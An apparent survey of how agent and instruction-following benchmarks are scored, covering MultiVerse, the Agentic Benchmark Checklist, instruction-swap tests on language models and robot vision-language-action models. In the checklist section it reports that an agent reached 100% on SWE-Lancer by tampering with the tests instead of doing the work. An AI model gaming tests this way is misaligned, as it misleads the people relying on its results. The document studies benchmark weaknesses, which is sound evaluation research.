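*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that simulates 35 online services, such as email, calendars and payment systems. Code checks the final state of these services, and language-model judges check the agent's changes, its final message and whether it followed instructions about how to work. An agent has to pass every check that applies to the task.

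One of their tasks shows why a single check isn't enough. The user wants the agent to find an album and send a link to a group chat. The agent must write the message as a list of two items with the link at the end, then report to the user in one sentence, without a summary. The reference report is "All requested tasks have been completed." An agent that only sent that sentence as a fixed reply would match the reference report exactly, and it would never put a link in the wrong place because it sends no link. It would still fail because the message is missing from the group chat.

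The rule about the link applies only if the agent sends one. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of instructions for agents, leaves such conditional rules out of the score when their condition doesn't arise, while Yang and colleagues count them as passed. Counting them as passed can make an agent that attempts less appear to break fewer rules, though it can't make an idle agent succeed on a task that requires a change. Yang and colleagues' separate figures for rule violations are therefore best read alongside the success rates.

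The check on the final message, which is especially important for recognizing a proper refusal, was also the least reliable. Human reviewers examined 100 of these decisions and judged 38 of the messages to be failures, six of which the judges had passed. Empty or irrelevant messages should be easier to catch than subtly wrong ones, but this error rate is a reason to test a stock refusal as well.

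### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which sets requirements for designing agent benchmarks and reporting results. These include making the correct outcome complex enough that guesses and trivial changes are unlikely to match it, and reporting the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

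Of the ten popular benchmarks assessed, only GAIA, a test for general assistants, met the reporting requirement. It included results from a search engine, which is simpler than an agent but does much more than an inactive one. The two baselines aren't interchangeable, because a search engine shows how many questions are easy to look up and an inactive agent shows whether the scoring gives points for doing nothing.

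The checklist comes with an example report for BIRD, a benchmark on writing database queries. A do-nothing agent scores 0% in it, which shows only that the benchmark doesn't reward inaction. The report's conclusion that this confirms the evaluation's rigor is too strong, because 11.65% of the reference queries are wrong, according to the same report. A zero score for inaction also doesn't rule out deliberate cheating. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could get 100% on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, by tampering with the tests instead of doing the work.

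Yang and colleagues, who developed MultiVerse, applied the checklist to it and five similar benchmarks. Only MultiVerse reported a trivial agent, which sent one fixed, uninformative reply, used no tools and passed 0 of 397 tasks (the released set has 396). MultiVerse also met the most requirements, 28 of the 33 that applied, but its developers did the assessment themselves.

An agent that does nothing scores zero on MultiVerse, so a model's whole score is its lead over inaction. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest of the 12 models, averaged 18.7%, which is clearly better than doing nothing. On tau-bench's airline tasks, an agent that does nothing scores more than twice that.

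However, inaction is not the strongest trivial strategy on every MultiVerse task. In one group of 100 tasks, the agent needs information that only the user has and should ask for it. In 29.5% of attempts, the agent finished without any reply from the user. Only 4.7% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of those in which the user replied. Still, 248 attempts succeeded without a reply, so their success can't have come from asking, and three tasks account for more than half of them.

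In 169 of the 248, the agent picked one of several visible options and its usual choice happened to be right. On one task it had to choose among ten playlists, and in all 45 successful attempts it picked the same title, which suggested house music. The agent is again guessing from a list, but not at random, so a model whose usual choice is right succeeds almost every time instead of the one time in ten expected from uniform guessing.

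Making a less obvious option the correct answer would remove these successes, but it could reward models with different habits. On a task about choosing a branch of a software project, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 10 of the 14 attempts in which it didn't ask. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the opposite rule and passed none of its eight.

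## Changing the instruction while the input stays the same

Removing an instruction shows how well a model scores without it, but not whether the model would follow a different one. Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative equally well with and without the instruction to do so. Its answers may not depend on instructions at all, or it may default to this task when the instruction is missing but still do a different one when asked. To distinguish these cases, researchers keep the input and change the instruction so that the right answer changes too.

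The right answer for the review "A warm, funny film" is "positive" under the normal instruction to name the sentiment, and "negative" under a reversed instruction to name the opposite sentiment. A procedure that gives the same answer both times must get at least one wrong.

If a procedure ignores the instruction and gives the true sentiment with probability $q$, its expected score is $q$ on the normal half and $1-q$ on the reversed half. Its average is

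$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

however good it is at recognizing sentiment. The table gives expected scores on a balanced set of reviews. The last two rows assume a model that recognizes the sentiment of 90% of the reviews and judges each review the same way both times.

| Procedure | Normal | Reversed | Average | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
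| Always "positive" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Always the usual label | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Follows both instructions | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On the reversed half, 10% accuracy is more informative than 50%, because a model that scores 10% must recognize the sentiment and still give the usual label, while a model that scores 50% may be guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction-tuned models scored far below random guessing after seeing demonstrations with swapped labels.

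### Asking for the wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, changed the instruction while keeping the input the same on three tasks. The unusual instruction was to choose an incorrect option in multiple choice, give the opposite label in sentiment classification and give twice the right answer in arithmetic. They tested five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models with reasoning switched off, using three datasets per task and three wordings of each instruction.

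Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate (IFFR). It covers only the items that a model gets right under the normal instruction, and it is the share of those on which the model gives the same answer under the unusual one. If $y$ is the usual right answer and $\hat y^{\,s}$ and $\hat y^{\,ns}$ are the model's answers under the standard and non-standard instructions, then

$$\mathrm{IFFR} = P(\hat y^{\,ns} = y \mid \hat y^{\,s} = y)$$

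The table shows one dataset per task, with normal accuracy before the slash and the failure rate after it, both in per cent.

| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Film reviews | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2 / 95.7 | 82.5 / 93.6 | 8.7 / 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 81.1 / 98.0 | 84.6 / 84.1 | 5.9 / 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 90.6 / 80.7 | 89.1 / 36.8 | 48.3 / 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 92.8 / 25.1 | 90.4 / 49.9 | 78.3 / 5.2 |
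| 27 billion | 95.0 / 4.2 | 92.0 / 8.6 | 97.0 / 17.7 |

On film reviews, the smallest model scored 82.5% under the normal instruction and 16.7% under the reversed one. Its average of 49.6% is almost exactly what a procedure that ignores the instruction would get. The 27-billion-parameter model averaged 89.0%.

The failure rate should also be compared with a baseline. A model that responded to the unusual instruction with a random permitted answer would fail 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two labels. The 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate of 25.1% on reading comprehension is therefore no better than random choice, although it is a large improvement on 98.0%.

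In arithmetic, a low failure rate is weak evidence of compliance, because any number other than the original answer lowers the rate. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 of the 180 problems under the normal instruction. Under the changed instruction, it gave a different number on most of those, but that number may not have been the doubled answer. Checking outputs against the doubled answer as well would show how often the model complied.

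The averages also hide large effects of wording. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model had a failure rate of 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across the three wordings. For the spread to be that large, the rate must have been about 6% or less with one wording and about 85% or more with another. A test that used only one wording could have made the model seem able to follow the instruction almost every time or hardly ever.

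On multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina compared only the probabilities of the permitted answers. This rules out format errors, but it can hide what the model would have written. In one example from *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked for a forecast of how many readers would get it right. Qwen3-4B almost always started by answering the quoted question, so the permitted forecasts had almost no probability, but the scoring program still returned a forecast. Adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers reveals this problem without labelled data.

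### Instructions that conflict with training habits

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) collects instructions that conflict with what models usually learn from example answers. The benchmark has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. One asks for three sentences with one, two and three typos respectively. In another, the model must get exactly five of ten easy questions right. Language models grade the replies. After the team had chosen a judge and prompt for each type, the judges agreed with human experts on 98% of a validation set.

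The best of the 2025 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 75.7% in English. The largest Qwen3 model scored 54.2% in its reasoning version and 40.3% in its non-reasoning version. The non-reasoning version ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on this benchmark, and its scores by task type ranged from 85.4% on writing code without comments to 21.9% on giving deliberately wrong answers. Models may leave comments out of short code by default, which would raise the 85.4% figure.

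*Inverse IFEval* doesn't pair each unusual instruction with a normal one. If a model is told to make three typos and makes two, it may have tried to comply and miscounted. In one type of task, the model has to notice that a question is faulty. One such question says that two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day and asks for the total after 20 days. The correct answer, 1,520, is missing from the options, which run from 1,516 to 1,519. No instruction tells the model to point this out, so a low score on this type of task isn't a failure to follow an instruction.

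In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) took questions from five datasets and first asked models for the label of the right option, as a normal version for comparison. They then asked for the option's text, or for that text in capitals, backwards or with a number increased by one. The models could reason before answering.

GPT-4o gave the label of the correct answer for 81% of the questions and the text of the correct answer for 77%. When it had to change the letters of that text, for example by reversing them, it was right 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 36% on labels to 16% on text and 1% on changed text. These models are old, but the comparison still shows how much a score can fall when only the requested form of the answer changes.

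### When an unusual instruction is also harder

A wrong answer to an unusual instruction doesn't prove that the model ignored the instruction, which may be harder to follow than the usual one. Writing a phrase backwards is harder than choosing a letter, and giving the opposite sentiment takes one more step than giving the sentiment. The instructions may also be unnatural. Zhang, Lei and colleagues accept that theirs need not be useful in practice and compare them to IQ tests, which measure an ability with problems that people rarely meet. That comparison doesn't address the difference in difficulty, but several controls can reduce the difference or show its effect.

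One control is to classify the errors. Suppose the right answer is "Paris" and the instruction is to write it backwards. A model that writes "Paris" got the answer right but didn't apply the instruction, while one that writes "nodnoL" applied the instruction to the wrong city. Murthy and colleagues built lists of such errors, which let a program classify about 80% of wrong outputs. They suggest that many of the unclassified errors are more serious failures to follow the instruction, but the unclassified errors probably also include partly successful attempts, such as a reversal with two letters in the wrong order.

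A related measure checks whether a model follows an instruction, regardless of whether its answer is correct. *ChEF* (2023), a framework for evaluating models that take images and text, compares the model's new answer with its earlier one. If a model answers B and then answers II when told to use Roman numerals, it has followed the instruction even if B was wrong. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) uses a looser check that accepts any answer of the type the instruction asks for.

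When there are only two labels, each input has only one possible wrong answer, so error types don't help. Neutral labels are more useful. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023) compares usual, neutral and reversed labels. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a version of this test in which the neutral labels for positive and negative are "foo" and "bar". Both neutral and reversed labels require the model to apply an unfamiliar rule, but only reversed labels conflict with the usual meaning. If a model can use "foo" and "bar" but not reversed labels, the unfamiliar rule alone doesn't explain the failure. The 2023 study found that larger models generally did better with usual and neutral labels, while results with reversed labels differed greatly between models.

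Another control uses an instruction that leaves the answer unchanged. Murthy and colleagues, for example, told models to add one to the answer if it was a number, on questions whose answer was a word. The instruction makes the correct output no harder to write, but the largest models still lost about 10% to 15% on most instructions of this kind.

People don't always follow odd instructions literally either. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), some participants were asked to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, but the feedback gave the right answers for entailment. They quickly reinterpreted the instruction to fit the feedback. A model that follows its demonstrations over a conflicting instruction may be doing something similar, so a fair test shouldn't include demonstrations that contradict the instruction. Conflicting demonstrations can't explain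 Farajidizaji and Raina's results, because their prompts contain no demonstrations.

### Swapping a robot's task

In robot benchmarks, the two instructions can be closer in difficulty, because both can be ordinary tasks from the robot's training. Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the Goal set of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for such models, ten different tasks share the same scene. In the Object set, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a model can identify the task from the scene alone.

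A model that received only images, trained for *LangForce* (2026), completed 99.6% of the Object tasks and 9.8% of the Goal tasks. The Goal result is about what a robot would get by choosing one of the ten tasks at random and carrying it out perfectly. The standard model, which also received instructions, completed 98.8% of the Object tasks and 97.4% of the Goal tasks.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, gave blank instructions to OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available robot model, and its success on the Object tasks hardly changed. They then changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still went for the original object. The blank instructions had shown that the robot could do its usual task without being told to, but only the change of target showed that it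 didn't switch to a different task when told to.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran two tests on OpenVLA-OFT and Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$ model. In the first, they replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene and recorded which task the robot completed. In the second, they replaced the instruction with gibberish or an empty string.

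| | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: completes the swapped-in task | 97% | 97% |
| Goal: completes the intended task, instruction unreadable | 10–13% | 7–12% |
| Object: completes the swapped-in task | 0–1% | 28% |
| Object: completes the intended task, instruction unreadable | 97–100% | 62–72% |

OpenVLA-OFT's failure on the Object tasks is hard to explain by a general inability to use language, because it completed almost every swapped-in task when the scene allowed several tasks. A single version trained on both kinds of scene behaved the same way, completing 98% of the swapped-in Goal tasks and none of the Object ones.

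The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ show that removing the instruction isn't enough to tell how much it affects the model. The model still completed most Object tasks without a readable instruction, which suggests that the instruction mattered little. But a conflicting instruction often disrupted the usual behavior without producing the requested behavior. With such an instruction, the model completed the scene's usual task only 30% of the time, the requested task 28% of the time and neither 42% of the time.

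A model can also fail on a blank instruction for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT still had 96.0% success on the Object tasks with an empty prompt, but SmolVLA, another robot model, dropped from 89.2% to 0%. SmolVLA still had the same scenes, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused much of the drop, as can also happen when a definition is deleted.

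### New combinations of familiar instructions

A robot can pass the swap test by treating each instruction as a code for a memorized task. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to detect this. Its 75 training tasks share only six starting scenes, so a robot that always carried out one fixed task in each scene would complete 6 of the 75, or 8%.

They measure this ambiguity by the *scene entropy*, the average uncertainty about the task for someone who knows only the scene. If each task has equally many demonstrations, and scene $s$ allows $K_s$ of the $K$ tasks, it is

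$$H = \sum_s \frac{K_s}{K}\log_2 K_s$$

This gives 3.78 bits for RoboFollow, against 0.88 for LIBERO.

After testing the training tasks, Guo and colleagues moved the objects, combined familiar words into new instructions, or did both. They scored separately whether the robot chose the right object or action (intent) and whether it carried out the movement (execution), so that a dropped block doesn't count as a misunderstood instruction. These are intent scores for $\pi_{0.5}$ in the scene that tests colors, sizes, shapes and actions:

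| Test | With instruction | Empty instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 100.0 | 16.6 | 83.4 |
| Objects in new positions | 77.5 | 18.5 | 59.0 |
| New combinations of words | 32.4 | 23.1 | 9.3 |
| Both changes | 34.2 | 19.3 | 14.9 |

The instruction raises the robot's score by more than 80 points on the training tasks but by only 9 with new combinations of words, although the robot had learned the words and the movements in training. The perfect score on the training tasks is therefore weak evidence that the robot understands the parts of an instruction. In the scene that tests spatial relations, the difference for new combinations was much larger, 58.0 against 16.6, so the weakness depends on what the words describe.

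Low scores on this benchmark can have other causes. OpenVLA-OFT had an intent score of only 9.8 on the training tasks in the spatial scene. It had not learned those tasks, so its low scores on the altered versions don't show how it responds to a new instruction.

### Telling a robot how to move

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, kept the task the same and changed the instruction on how to do it. They collected failed attempts by five robot models and had a language model write a correction for each, such as "move the gripper further right". They then reran each attempt from the same starting position with either the correction or its opposite, such as "move the gripper further left". For comparison, they also retried the task with only a new random seed.

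Of the 684 failed attempts, 20.9% succeeded when retried without advice, 10.2% when retried with the correction and 8.2% when retried with the inverted correction. The right advice was barely better than the wrong advice, and both were worse than no advice.

The prompt's added length can't explain the losses. Park and colleagues tested this by appending a neutral sentence of about the same length, which only asked the robot to follow the instruction and succeed. The neutral sentence recovered 19.7% of the attempts, nearly as many as the retry, and did better than the correction for all five models. Some corrections were wrong, but 44 of the 50 checked manually identified the real cause of the failure.

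Success is an indirect measure, since a robot can follow a correction and still drop the object. Park and colleagues therefore compared the robot's paths under opposite corrections. The paths differed in the requested direction in 53.5% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. When they trained the models on instructions that describe each stage of a movement, the figure rose to 84.4%. Models given the same extra training with only the original instructions scored 52.7%.

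The advice now changed how the trained models moved, but it hardly affected whether they succeeded. Corrections recovered 12.1% of their failed attempts, about the same as the neutral sentence (11.8%) and fewer than a retry (14.4%).

Park and colleagues also built tasks in which only the instruction contains the necessary information. In one, the robot must pick up a carrot by its green or its orange end, and each end is correct in half of the episodes. A robot that ignores this part of the instruction will choose the correct end about half the time. Among successful pickups, the original models chose the correct end 54.5% of the time and the models with the new training 35.3%. The new training mostly covered directions of movement and rarely which part of an object to hold.
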